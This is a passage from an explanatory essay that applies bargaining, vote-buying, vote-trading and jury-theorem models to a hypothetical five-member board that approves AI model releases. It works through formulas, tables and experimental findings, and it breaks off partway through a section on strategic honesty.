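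The model's assumptions favor the proposer. The tester has to believe that rejecting the motion would delay the release by 24 months, although a developer with a finished AI model would probably return with a better offer. The tester must also dislike an early release no more than a late one. If it dislikes each month too early twice as much as each month too late, a default of 10 months gets the developer a release after four months instead of two. In *The Setter Model* (2012), Rosenthal acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

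### Who makes the next offer

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020), in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*, relax the take-it-or-leave-it assumption. In their model, the chair makes the first proposal. If the committee rejects it, there is some probability that the median member makes the next one; otherwise the chair proposes again. The chair and the median member must both agree to any change. Each round carries a small risk that talks break down and the default takes effect.

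Suppose the developer has the chair's role and the tester is the median member. If the risk of a breakdown is close to zero and *c* is the tester's chance of making the next offer, the formula for the agreed delay is:

Delay in months = *d* − 2(1 − *c*)(*d* − 6)

This holds for defaults longer than six months, and the delay is always between zero and six months, inclusive. When *c* = 0, it reduces to Romer and Rosenthal's result.

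| Delay if talks fail | Tester never makes an offer | Tester has a 25% chance | Tester has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| 10 months | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | None | 3 months | 6 months |
| 24 months | None | None | 6 months |

A 50% chance of writing the next motion is enough for the tester to get its favourite date, whatever the default. A 25% chance helps the tester when the default is moderate, but not when it is 24 months.

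OpenAI's safety committee can require safety measures as well as halt a release, so it can change the chief executive's proposals. A committee that could only approve or reject them would be closer to the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

Letting the *developer* make several proposals can have the opposite effect. The example board had no stable majority among three release plans, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 3–2. Suppose C is the default, only the developer may write motions, and its favourite is A. If it can make only one proposal, it settles for B, because A would lose to C.

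Now suppose the developer can make two proposals. It proposes A first. The members know that if they reject A, the developer will propose B next, and B will beat C. They are in effect choosing between A and B, and A wins 3–2. The public-interest member provides the third vote because it likes B least, even though C is its favourite.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, prove the much more general result that if one person can keep making proposals, and each successful proposal becomes the new default, that person gets their favourite outcome whatever the initial default. This holds even when the voters look ahead and the proposer can't commit to future proposals. It requires policies that can vary in enough ways that the proposer can always find a change a majority would support. A vote on the date, the customers and the safeguards together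 might meet this condition, but a vote on the date alone doesn't. If only the date is up for a vote, a default of three months stays at three months however often the developer tries to change it.

Romer and Rosenthal point out one advantage of having a single proposer. The board always reaches a decision, even when open majority voting would cycle through the options without settling on one.

### Dividing a fixed benefit

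Besides choosing a single number like a release date, a board may have to divide something valuable, such as a shared project's computing time. David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model of bargaining in legislatures is the standard way to analyse that kind of division.

Suppose the five members have a benefit worth 1 to divide. In each round, a lottery picks one member, with equal chances, to propose a division, and the board votes on it immediately. Bargaining ends if the proposal passes; otherwise, another lottery picks the next proposer. Members value anything they would get a round later at 0.9 of what it would be worth now, a number called the *discount factor*.

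We can find the equilibrium by assuming that members don't reward or punish each other for earlier rounds, so each new round looks the same as the last. The five members are then in identical positions before the lottery, so each can expect 1/5, or 0.2, if they agree without delay and waste nothing.

A member who votes down a proposal can expect 0.2 in the next round, which is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 now. A member will therefore vote yes if offered at least 0.18 and no if offered less.

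With a quota of three, the proposer needs two partners, so it offers 0.18 to each of two members and nothing to the other two, and keeps 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. With a quota of five, it must give 0.18 to each of the other four members, 0.72 in total, and keeps 0.28. Waiting would be worth 0.18 to the proposer too, so it prefers either result.

The calculation assumed that each member expects 0.2, which still needs checking. With a quota of three, a member proposes one time in five and gets 0.64. The other four times in five, it has an even chance of being a partner and getting 0.18. Its expected share is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.128 + 0.072 = 0.2, as assumed. With a quota of five, the expected share is also 0.2 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.2.

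*Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (Agranov, 2020) gives the general formula. With *n* members, a quota of *q* and a discount factor of *δ*, each partner gets *δ*/*n* and the proposer keeps 1 − (*q* − 1)*δ*/*n*.

| Quota | Proposer keeps | Each partner gets | Members who get nothing | Each member's expected share before the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.20 |
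| 5 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.20 |

The expected shares are equal because each member is equally likely to win the right to propose. They match the Shapley–Shubik index, which also gives each member one fifth. But over a few decisions, the actual shares can be very unequal. With a quota of three, each member has a 40% chance of getting nothing from any one decision.

The more patient members are, the larger the share the proposer must give them for their votes. With a quota of three, the proposer would keep 0.8 of the total if the discount factor were 0.5, but only 0.6 if it were 1, meaning that members valued a later share as much as an immediate one.

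The assumption that members ignore the past matters because, without it, sufficiently patient members can sustain any division by punishing anyone who departs from it. The notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2011) show that this requires at least five members and a discount factor above (*n* + 2)/(2(*n* − 1)), where *n* is the number of members. For five members that threshold is 0.875, so at 0.9 the rules alone do not determine who gets what. The notes object that such punishments require every member to know the complete history of the bargaining, which is unrealistic if members come and go.

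### If the developer always proposes

Members can demand 0.18 for their votes only because they might propose later. Suppose instead that the developer writes every motion and the quota is three, and let *w* be the share each of the other four members expects. The developer picks two of them at random and offers each 0.9*w*, the value of waiting. Each member is picked half of the time, so *w* = 0.5 × 0.9*w* = 0.45*w*. Only *w* = 0 satisfies this, so the developer keeps everything.

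Requiring unanimity doesn't help the other four members. Each is now a partner every time, so *w* = 0.9*w*, and *w* is again zero. Any of them could veto the division, but a veto would only lead to another offer from the same developer one round later.

This result under unanimity depends on the other four losing something by waiting. If they lost nothing, the equation would become *w* = *w*, which any value satisfies, and they could hold out for more. Under majority rule, *w* would equal half of itself even then, so it would still be zero, because the developer can always replace a partner who asks for too much.

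If the lottery gave the developer half of the proposals and each of the others an eighth, the developer would expect about 0.35 of the benefit and the others about 0.16 each. The developer gets less than half because its good prospects lead it to require a larger share in return for its vote. When other members propose, they leave it out and choose partners who will accept less.

Sharing the right to propose may not be enough to limit a proposer's power if members know whose turn comes next. Suppose five members take turns in a published order and a proposal needs three votes. If the next proposer is going to take everything, the other three members gain nothing by waiting. The current proposer needs only two of their votes, so it can take everything too. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2014) show in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* that this happens in a broad class of bargaining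 games. If members can rule out enough of the possible proposers one round ahead, the first proposer takes the whole benefit, however patient the others are. Choosing the proposer by lottery before each round would protect the other members better than a rota.

### What proposers take in experiments

Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, tested the model with students in groups of five, who had $25 to divide by majority vote. Each student wrote a proposal, and the roll of a five-sided die decided which one went to a vote. Each time a proposal failed, the money shrank by a fifth (a discount factor of 0.8). Most sessions ran the bargaining 15 times, and the students received new identity numbers each time so that they couldn't reward or punish each other for earlier behavior.

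Half of the sessions used a closed rule, under which the group voted on the proposal immediately. The other half used an open rule, under which another randomly chosen member could either send the proposal to a vote or propose an amendment.

| | Closed rule, predicted | Closed rule, observed | Open rule, predicted | Open rule, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share | $17 | $8.30 | $13 | $6.21 |
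| Best-paid other member | $4 | $6.62 | $6 | $5.47 |
| Proposals passing in the first round | 100% | 96% | 50% | 75% |

The observed shares are averages for the proposals that passed. Proposers got more than anyone else under both rules, and they got the most when nobody could amend their proposals. But they got only about half of what the theory predicts.

Students quickly learned to leave members out under the closed rule. In the last five elections, 65% of the proposals gave the two worst-off members $2 or less between them. Under the open rule, 4% did, since an excluded member might get the chance to rewrite the proposal.

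The students were much slower to exploit their partners. Members always voted against shares below $4 and nearly always accepted $5 or more. Five dollars is an equal share of the $25 and seems to have served as a rule of thumb for a fair offer. Almost no proposers tried keeping $15 and paying two partners $5 each, although, given how the students voted, this would have earned them $13.38 on average, allowing for rejections.

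Frechette and colleagues ran a further closed-rule experiment to test whether the students simply needed more practice. It had 25 elections and included a graduate student who followed a computer program that made increasingly greedy proposals. The other students knew that one participant was following a program, but not who it was or how the program worked. In the last three elections, proposers asked for an average of $12.05. In three elections, the graduate student offered partners $4 or $4.50, close to the theoretical prediction, and the partners refused every time. All three of the graduate student's $15–$5–$5 proposals passed. More experience brings proposers closer to the prediction, but the partners' refusals probably stop them from reaching it.

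*The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2020) pooled the data from all experiments on majority-rule versions of the model up to 2018. It estimated the proposer's share directly and found little support for the theory's prediction. It also found strong evidence that members punish proposers whose motions fail, as well as the members who supported them. Such punishment contradicts the assumption that each round starts afresh, and it gives proposers a reason to claim a smaller share.

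#### Talking before the vote

The students in these experiments barely talked while bargaining, but board members would. Agranov and Chloe Tergiman let members of five-person committees send each other messages before the proposal. As Agranov recounts, proposers then took significantly more under majority rule. Most of the messages were private, and members used them to tell the proposer how little they would accept. They were competing for a place in the majority, and the proposer picked those who would accept the least. Under unanimity, nobody could be left out, and most messages were public appeals to fairness. The shares became more equal, and the members agreed sooner.

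A developer that meets the other members one at a time before a majority vote is in a similar position to those proposers. A rule that motions may be discussed only in front of the whole board would remove some of this advantage.

A veto can matter more than the right to propose. In three-member committees studied by John Kagel, Hankyoung Sung and Eyal Winter, proposers with a veto got significantly larger shares than proposers without one. The researchers separated the two powers in a further test and found that the veto was worth more. Four members with vetoes got nothing in the earlier calculation, but there the developer also had a veto and was the only member who could ever make proposals.

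In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, unanimity and larger groups both led to more failed first proposals and more costly delay, although the theory predicts that a board will agree at once whatever the quota. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) offer an explanation for the effect of unanimity. A member who votes no under unanimity suggests that they will want more for their vote, and the proposer has to offer it, whereas under majority rule the proposer can replace them.

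Proposers can also entrench themselves. Agranov, Christopher Cotton and Tergiman ran repeated games in which a proposer kept the role for as long as a majority supported them. Proposers stayed in power for long periods by rewarding the same partners. When a new proposer was chosen at random each time, most groups divided the money equally among all members. Standard theory predicted the same outcomes under both rules.

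### A chair with one vote

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, gives its chair one vote, the same as every other voting member. But the chair also proposes the policy that the committee votes on. Between 1974 and 2008, the committee always adopted the chair's proposal, according to Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, although members dissented in about a third of meetings.

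This record could mean that the chair dominates the committee, or that the chair proposes only what the committee would accept. *The Role of the Chairman* supports the second explanation. Losing a vote could damage the chair's credibility and the committee's, so the chair makes only proposals that can win a clear majority.

Telling the two apart requires knowing what each member wanted. In *Majority Rule, Consensus Building, and the Power of the Chairman*, Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea (2004) went through the committee's records for 1970 to 1978, when Arthur Burns was chair, and recorded the interest rate each member said they wanted. They found that Burns had disproportionate influence. Their later book, *Committee Decisions on Monetary Policy*, put his weight in the committee's decisions at about 40% to 50%, according to Riboni and Ruge-Murcia. With twelve voting members, an equal weight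 would be about 8%.

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia doubt that members' statements reveal their true preferences, especially the chair's. If Burns named a rate he expected the others to accept, that rate would be close to the final decision even if he had wanted a different one. An estimate based on his statements would then overstate his influence.

They avoid the problem by inferring the committee's decision process from the rates it set and the inflation and unemployment data available at the time. Their data cover 274 meetings under five chairs. They compare three versions of their bargaining model, which differ in how likely the median member is to make a counter-proposal, with a model in which the chair dictates the rate and changes it only when the gap is large enough.

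The data fit a "moderately inclusive" chair better than a dictatorial one, both for the whole period and under each chair separately. The resulting decisions look like those of the consensus model in *Monetary Policy by Committee* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2010), where changing the rate takes more than a simple majority. The rate stays the same if it is between the rates the chair and the median member want, and otherwise moves only to the nearer of the two.

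In the release example, the developer wants no delay and the tester wants six months. A committee that worked this way would cut a 10-month default to six months, not two, and would leave a three-month default unchanged. The proposer's advantage would then be mostly the power to block changes it dislikes.

This is fairly good evidence that a single proposer can't push a committee far from its median member, at least when the other members can make counterproposals. But the data can't show whether the chair or the median member preferred higher rates, because, as Riboni and Ruge-Murcia explain, the same interest rates would result if the two swapped preferences.

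The Federal Reserve is also an imperfect comparison for an approval board. Its default is usually the interest rate set at the last meeting, which few members would find disastrous, and the committee can correct a mistake at its next meeting. A developer may face a default that everyone dislikes, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. The Fed chair, unlike a developer, also has no company's profits at stake.

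### Is a release a benefit to divide?

Choosing a release date fits Romer and Rosenthal's model better than Baron and Ferejohn's, because the members mostly disagree about what should happen rather than who gets what. In Baron and Ferejohn's model, members accept a share of 0.18 because delay hurts everyone equally. Delaying a release may hurt the developer badly and the tester not at all, while the rival gains from every extra week. The tester and the rival would then have no reason to accept a small share just to finish quickly.

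The harm from a release also affects members who voted against it. Suppose a release creates a benefit worth 1 to divide but harms each of the five members by 0.22. The total harm is 1.1, so the members as a group would be better off without it. Each member's expected payoff before a release would be (1 − 1.1)/5 = −0.02, and waiting a round would be worth −0.018.

With random proposers and a quota of three, the release still passes. A partner accepts any share of at least 0.202, which limits its net loss to 0.018 after the 0.22 harm from the release. If it refuses, it can expect the release to go ahead in the next round anyway, perhaps without any compensation. The proposer keeps 0.596, a net gain of 0.376 after its own share of the harm. Under unanimity, a member could refuse every time, so a release that harmed the group as a whole would not pass.

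People may also care more about the policy itself than the bargaining model allows. In *Majoritarian Bargaining over Budgetary Divisions and Policy* (Baranski, Haas and Morton, 2020), participants bargained over a sum of money and a donation to a political interest group at the same time, and they gave up money to get the donation they preferred. A public-interest member who objects to a release on principle may therefore refuse a share that it would accept under the model.

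But offering members something to divide can still change the policy they choose. Agranov describes an experiment in which three members with different favourite policies bargained either over the policy alone or over the policy and a sum of money. Theory predicted that they would choose the median member's favourite policy without the money, and one closer to an extreme with it. Adding the money shifted the average policy in the predicted direction and made first proposals much more likely to pass.

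On an approval board, the equivalent of the money might be early access to the model, a contract to test it or a share of computing time. If the developer can put these benefits in the same motion as the release date, it can form a majority without winning over the median member. It can seek votes from whichever members value the benefits most, even if those members would have opposed the date on its own.

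## Can votes be bought, traded or forced?

A proposer can win votes by writing benefits for other members into a motion, where the whole board can see them. Colleagues or outsiders may also make promises or threats to members privately. Three votes pass a motion on the example board, and a buyer can sometimes secure them by paying far less than three members would lose from the decision.

### Paying for decisive votes

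Suppose a company without a seat asks the example board to approve its model. All five members are opposed, because each would lose 100 from the release. The company privately promises each member 1 for a yes vote, plus another 100 if that vote turns out to be pivotal. Each member then faces these results:

| Other members voting yes | Result for a member who votes no | Result for a member who votes yes |
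|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 (loses 100, receives 101) |
| 3 or 4 | −100 | −99 |

Voting yes always leaves a member 1 better off, so all five members vote yes. The motion passes 5–0. Because no vote is pivotal, the company pays only 5 in total for a decision that costs the members 500. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) proves that this works for committees of any size under any rule short of unanimity. Discussing the offers beforehand doesn't help the members, because each of them still gains by breaking a promise to vote no.

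A single official with the same loss would have wanted at least 100, so bribing the board costs less than bribing one person. The company could also bribe only four of the five members, since no single member could change the result of a 4–1 vote either.

The scheme has demanding conditions. The company must see how each member voted, and the members must believe that it would pay 303 if exactly three of them voted yes. They must also care about the outcome but not about how they themselves vote. But a buyer may have other cheap methods. *Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2020) found that a leader can get votes for nearly nothing by approaching members one at a time and promising to pay only if the policy passes.

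Dal Bó's scheme fails under a unanimity rule because every yes vote is then pivotal, so the company has to compensate all five members. Under a secret ballot, the company can't tell whose vote was pivotal. It can still promise to pay members if the release goes ahead, but it then has to cover the full loss of three members.

| How the board decides | Approximate cost of buying the release |
|---|---|
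| One member decides alone | 100 |
| Three votes of five, cast publicly | 5 |
| Three votes of five, cast secretly | 300 |
| All five votes | 500 |

A board can get some of the protection of unanimity without requiring it. If one member would refuse any bribe, a quota of four makes the other four pivotal and raises the price to 400. Dal Bó also considers letting members vote secretly on whether to require unanimity for a particular motion. The price is 500 if one member's vote is enough to require it, 400 if two are needed and 300 if three are needed. But if one vote is enough, each member effectively has a veto over every release.

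A buyer who can't tie payments to pivotal votes may still pay much less than the members lose. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) studies members who don't know how strongly their colleagues object. Suppose a board has five members, and each member's loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200 and known only to that member. To be certain of three votes by making offers to only three members, the company must offer each 200, or 600 in total. If it makes the same offer to all five, about 41.5 each is enough, or 207 in total.

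The extra offers lower the price because each member weighs the bribe against their loss multiplied by the chance that their vote is decisive. If members vote yes whenever their loss is below some cutoff *v*, a member at the cutoff expects to lose *v* × 6*p*²(1 − *p*)² by voting yes, where *p* = *v*/200. This expected loss never exceeds 41.5, so with a higher bribe a member at any cutoff gains by voting yes, and everyone votes yes.

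Threats work the same way. When each member approves 90% of models independently, a member of the example board is pivotal about 5% of the time. A member who would lose 100 from a release therefore has reason to give in to any threat of a loss greater than 5. Whoever makes the threat loses nothing if the member complies.

### When someone bids against the buyer

Dal Bó's company is the only buyer. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two rival buyers, one who makes offers first and one who responds last. Suppose the members don't mind which way they vote, and a campaign group will spend up to 60 to stop the release. The company, which offers first, must make its majority too expensive for the group to break.

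| Members the company pays | Members the group must win back | Payment to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 60 | 180 |
| 4 | 2 | 30 | 120 |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 100 |

The company spends least by paying every member. If the release is worth less than 100 to the company, it offers nothing and the group wins. In general, on a board of *n* equal members with a quota of *q*, the company must spend *n*/(*n* − *q* + 1) times the group's budget to win. On a five-member board, that is 1.67 times the budget with a quota of three, 2.5 times with a quota of four and five times with a quota of five. The protection therefore depends on how much the group can spend. A group with only 6 would raise the price of a majority to just 10.

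Unanimity also makes it cheap to buy a refusal. A buyer who moved first to block the release would only have to match the other side's budget, because it would need to keep only one member's vote. *Sequential legislative lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) calculates the same imbalance for the United Nations Security Council, where five countries have vetoes. The side that moves first needs about 6.43 times its opponent's budget to pass a resolution, but only an equal budget to block one.

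Vote buying can produce a 5–0 vote in both models. In Dal Bó's model, the extra yes votes persuade members that their own votes don't matter, while in Groseclose and Snyder's, they mean the opposing buyer has to win back more members. Unanimous approval of a release is therefore weak evidence that nobody bought votes.

In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider 2019), students played two rival vote buyers, and a computer cast the votes of seven legislators. When the legislators were almost indifferent, the theory predicted that the first buyer would pay all seven. When they strongly preferred the status quo and the second buyer had little at stake, it predicted that the first buyer would pay only four. The most common number of payments matched the prediction in four of the five scenarios with identical legislators, but the averages did not. The theory's predictions were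 less accurate when both buyers made their offers at the same time.

### Developers who vote on each other's releases

Developers that vote on each other's models can trade votes without any money changing hands. Suppose the developer and the rival each have a model to release in every round, and each needs the other's vote. A developer gains *b* from its own release and loses *c* from the other's, where *b* is larger than *c*. If both vote yes, each gets *b* − *c* per round. A developer that votes no while the other votes yes gets *b* once, but the other then refuses all its later releases. With a discount factor of *δ*, keeping the trade going is worthwhile if:

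(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ *c*/*b*

If *b* is 10 and *c* is 6, the discount factor must be at least 0.6 for the trade to hold. At 0.9, keeping the trade is worth 40 to each developer, and breaking it is worth 10. The threshold is the same if the two take turns releasing models. A developer then loses *c* by voting yes now and gains *b* a round later, so it keeps the trade if *δb* is at least *c*.

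Safety affects this condition only through the developers' own gains and losses. Suppose each of the other three members also loses 5 from each release. Each release then brings a benefit of 10 and total losses of 21, but the trade lasts just as long.

The two companies may also refuse every release. If each expects the other to vote no, a company that votes yes loses *c* and gets nothing in return, so both keep blocking even safe models. If *c* is larger than *b*, no trade can last. Close competitors are therefore more likely to block each other, while companies that sell to different customers are more likely to trade votes.

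On the example board, trading votes with the rival would not change the 1% limit. The rival already accepts more risk than the government tester, so even if it approved every release, the tester would still supply the third vote. But if another developer replaced the independent evaluator, the three developers could pass all of one another's releases without anyone else's support.

Trading can even hurt the traders. Suppose there are three developers, with *b* and *c* still 10 and 6, and each pair makes one trade that passes one release from each partner. Every developer gains 4 from each of its two trades but loses 12 from the trade between the other two, so all three end up 4 worse off. Brams and Riker described this "paradox of vote trading" in 1973. The usual defence of vote trading is that it lets people give up votes on matters they care little about to win on matters they care about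 more.

In *Reciprocity and Resistance to Comprehensive Reform*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) tested whether people trade votes when they can't make binding agreements. Groups of three voted in turn on three bills, each of which gave one member 6 points and took 2 points from each of the other two. The participants couldn't communicate, and they changed groups every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Of the members who stood to lose from the first bill, 67% voted for it when votes were public, compared with 35% under a secret ballot.

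Many of them were disappointed, since with public votes only about 30% of members whose own bill had passed went on to vote for a supporter's bill. Helping someone else is worthwhile only if the chance of a return vote is above 2/6, which is *c*/*b* again. This suggests that one-off trades are unreliable and that developers who meet repeatedly are better able to enforce trades.

In other sessions, the group could first vote on all three bills as a package, which would have given everyone 2 points but required unanimity. If anyone vetoed the package, the bills went to separate votes. The member whose bill would come up first vetoed the package 47% of the time when the separate votes would be public, and 25% of the time when they would be secret. A developer on an approval board might likewise reject safety rules that would benefit every member if it expects to gain more through private deals.

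### What each side can do without a deal

A party may also be able to get what it wants without winning a vote. Suppose a release would earn the developer 100, and the board can require it to spend part of that on safeguards. Each unit spent is worth one unit to the board. If there is no deal, the developer gets *D* and the board gets *B*. The mathematician John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution picks the spending *s* that maximises the product of the two sides' gains from agreeing:

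(100 − *s* − *D*) × (*s* − *B*)

The product is largest when the two gains are equal, which gives *s* = (100 − *D* + *B*)/2. A party that improves its own fallback by one unit therefore gets half a unit more from the deal.

| What happens without a deal | Developer gets | Board gets | Agreed spending on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stays unused | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The model stays unused, and the board learns from further tests | 0 | 20 | 60 |
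| The developer waits and uses the model internally | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| The developer leaves and releases the model in another country | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| The developer releases the model anyway and pays a penalty of 30 | 70 | 0 | 15 |
| The developer releases the model anyway, with no penalty | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Some economic models treat a fallback differently. In models where the two sides take turns making offers, which Ariel Rubinstein made standard in 1982, a threat to leave has no effect unless leaving is worth more than the deal already available. Two equally patient sides would split the 100 evenly, so a developer that could earn 40 in another country would still get only 50. Money the developer earns during the talks, for example from internal use, does improve its terms.

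If the penalty for ignoring a veto were 30, the board would get 30 in Rubinstein's model and 15 in Nash's. It can't get more than the penalty in either model, because the developer would rather pay it than give up more.

That cost includes fines, lost customers and lost access to chips, multiplied by the chance that anyone enforces the rule. A fine of 200 with a 10% chance of enforcement is worth at most 20 to the board. Microsoft's release in India without the joint board's approval and the reversal of Altman's dismissal at OpenAI both show how much the outcome depends on what people can do after a formal decision.

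### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | Cost in accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Vote trading and commercial blocking between developers | Recused members don't answer for the decision, and someone must judge who has a conflict |
| Secret ballot | Bribes, threats and trades tied to one member's vote | Nobody outside can tell who approved a harmful release |
| Penalties | Bribery, and deployment without approval | Power moves to whoever can impose or waive the penalty |
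| Protected terms of office | Threats to dismiss a member | A party can't remove a member who votes badly |

Recusals have the same effect as empty seats. If both developers on the example board withdraw and the quota stays at three, the highest risk the board will accept falls from 1% to 0.1%, the public-interest member's limit. If the quota drops to two, the evaluator decides and the limit is 0.5%. But with the lower quota, a buyer facing a secret ballot needs to compensate only two members instead of three.

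A secret ballot works best if the board announces only whether the motion passed. On a board of five, publishing a 5–0 tally reveals every vote. Dal Bó notes that a buyer who can see the tally could design a cheap but fragile bribery scheme around it.

Whether secrecy does more good than harm depends on what members risk by voting badly in public. Suppose a member who publicly approves a harmful release loses a position worth *A*, on top of the 100 that every member loses from the release itself. A buyer must then pay 5*A* or 3(100 + *A*), whichever is less. Under a secret ballot, the public can respond to a harmful release only by replacing the whole board, and the buyer must always pay 3(100 + *A*).

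If *A* is 20, buying the board costs 100 with public votes and 360 with secret ones. Once *A* reaches 150, secrecy no longer raises the price, and public votes let the public remove only the members who approved the release. Dal Bó therefore favours secrecy unless the pressure on members is both strong and well informed. A government tester whose ministry wants the release faces pressure to approve it rather than reject it, and a developer might win over the ministry by promising to invest in its projects.

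Protected terms can undermine this use of public voting. If a member can't lose the seat, *A* is close to zero except for reputation and conscience, so promises tied to pivotal votes become cheap again. Protected terms also don't stop a developer from offering a member a job afterwards, which would take a separate ban. Combining protected terms with a secret ballot keeps the price near 300, but then no one can hold an individual member responsible for a vote.

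## How should members vote when each knows something different?

Members may vote against their own evidence even when nobody has bribed or threatened them and they all want the same result. Each may have a *private signal*, evidence about a model's safety that the others lack. For example, the independent evaluator might have found a flaw in its tests, while the government tester has intelligence reports that support the opposite vote. The board would decide best by combining everything its members know, but a yes-or-no vote reveals very little of it.

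### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a group voting by majority can be more reliable than any of its members. His theorem applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It holds when every member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and whether one member is right doesn't affect the chance that any other is. For groups with an odd number of members, the probability that the majority is right then rises toward 1 as the group grows.

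If each member of the example board is right 70% of the time, the chance that at least three of the five are right is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

| Each member's chance of being right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The last row shows the theorem in reverse. When members are more often wrong than right, adding more of them makes the majority worse.

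The calculation also assumes that members vote *sincerely*, for whichever option their own evidence favours. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) found that sincere voting by everyone was not a Nash equilibrium in its model, meaning that at least one member could do better by voting differently, even though all the members wanted the group to make the right decision.

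### Why a member might ignore a warning

Suppose a release needs all five votes, half of all models are safe, and each member's signal is right 70% of the time. The evaluator's signal is a warning. The evaluator's vote changes the outcome only if the other four members vote yes.

If those four are voting sincerely, each has a safe signal. Each safe signal multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each warning divides them by the same amount. Four safe signals and one warning therefore give odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a 93% chance that the model is safe. An evaluator that wants the right result should vote yes despite its warning.

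But the other members can reason the same way. If everyone with a warning voted yes, the board would approve every model, and the evaluator could no longer learn anything from the four yes votes.

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out where this reasoning leads in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), a model of jury trials. With "approve" in place of "convict", members with a safe signal always vote yes, and members with a warning vote yes with some probability *s*. A member then votes yes with probability 0.7 + 0.3*s* if the model is safe and 0.3 + 0.7*s* if it is unsafe. Members with a warning are willing to vote either way only if the four other yes votes exactly cancel out their own signal:

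((0.7 + 0.3*s*) / (0.3 + 0.7*s*))⁴ = 0.7/0.3

The solution is *s* = 0.58, so a member with a warning approves 58% of the time. The same method works for a quota of four, where a member is pivotal when three of the others vote yes. (If the quota is four or five, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone always votes no, since a single yes vote would change nothing.)

| Quota | Members with a warning who approve | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models blocked | Unsafe models that pass if all vote sincerely | Safe models blocked if all vote sincerely |
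|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 18% | 11% | 36% | 3% | 47% |
| 5 | 58% | 18% | 49% | 0.2% | 83% |

Unanimity lets through slightly more unsafe models than majority rule and blocks three times as many safe ones. It gets a third of all decisions wrong, compared with 30% for a single member deciding alone. Adding members doesn't solve the problem. Under unanimity, a board of eleven would pass 21% of unsafe models and block 48% of safe ones, while under majority rule it would make each error 8% of the time.

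If all members voted sincerely under unanimity, the board would get 42% of decisions wrong because it would block nearly every model. Members therefore have a reason to approve despite some warnings, which reduces total errors but leads to many more unsafe releases.

#### Matching the quota to the stakes

These figures are based on the assumption that releasing an unsafe model is exactly as bad as blocking a safe one. The case against unanimity depends on that assumption, which someone worried about catastrophic harm would reject.

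Suppose all five members think an unsafe release is 20 times as bad as blocking a safe model. They then want to approve a model only if the odds that it is safe are better than 20 to 1. Under unanimity, a pivotal member with a warning faces odds of only 12.7 to 1, so it votes no. Members with safe signals still vote yes, because five safe signals give odds of 69 to 1. Everyone votes sincerely, and only 0.2% of unsafe models pass.

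Under majority rule, members with *safe* signals now have a reason to ignore them. If such a member is pivotal and the others vote sincerely, there are three safe signals and two warnings, so the odds of safety are only 2.3 to 1.

| How many times worse an unsafe release is than blocking a safe model | Quota at which all five can vote sincerely |
|---|---|
| 0.43 to 2.3 | 3 |
| 2.3 to 12.7 | 4 |
| 12.7 to 69 | 5 |

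Above 69, even five safe signals aren't enough, so the board should approve nothing until it has better tests. Founders who agree on the stakes can use this kind of calculation to choose a quota, but they also need to know how reliable the members' signals are.

### Talking before the vote

Feddersen and Pesendorfer assume that members vote without talking to each other. If the five members announced their signals before voting and thought the two errors equally bad, they would all want to approve the model when at least three signals were safe. The board would then make each error 16% of the time under any quota, including unanimity.

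*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) extends the model in two separate ways, by adding communication and by allowing a mistrial. With either addition, sincere voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity produces fewer errors than other rules. A mistrial matters because it changes when a vote is pivotal. If a five-member board releases a model on a unanimous yes, rejects it on a unanimous no and otherwise holds a new review, a member is pivotal when the other four all vote no as well as when they all vote yes. A pivotal member can therefore no longer be sure that the other four have good news.

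Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv found in 2007 that if members can talk before voting, the same set of outcomes is possible whether approval requires two votes, all but one, or any number in between. The members can agree on a decision and then all vote for it, so no single member can overturn it. Under unanimity, one member can still block an approval. The result describes what a board could achieve, but doesn't guarantee that its members will be honest.

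#### When honesty doesn't pay

Members with different aims may have a reason to lie. Suppose the public-interest member wants at least four safe signals before a release, while the other four members want at least three. The board needs unanimity, and the evaluator has a warning. It can consider three cases before it speaks:

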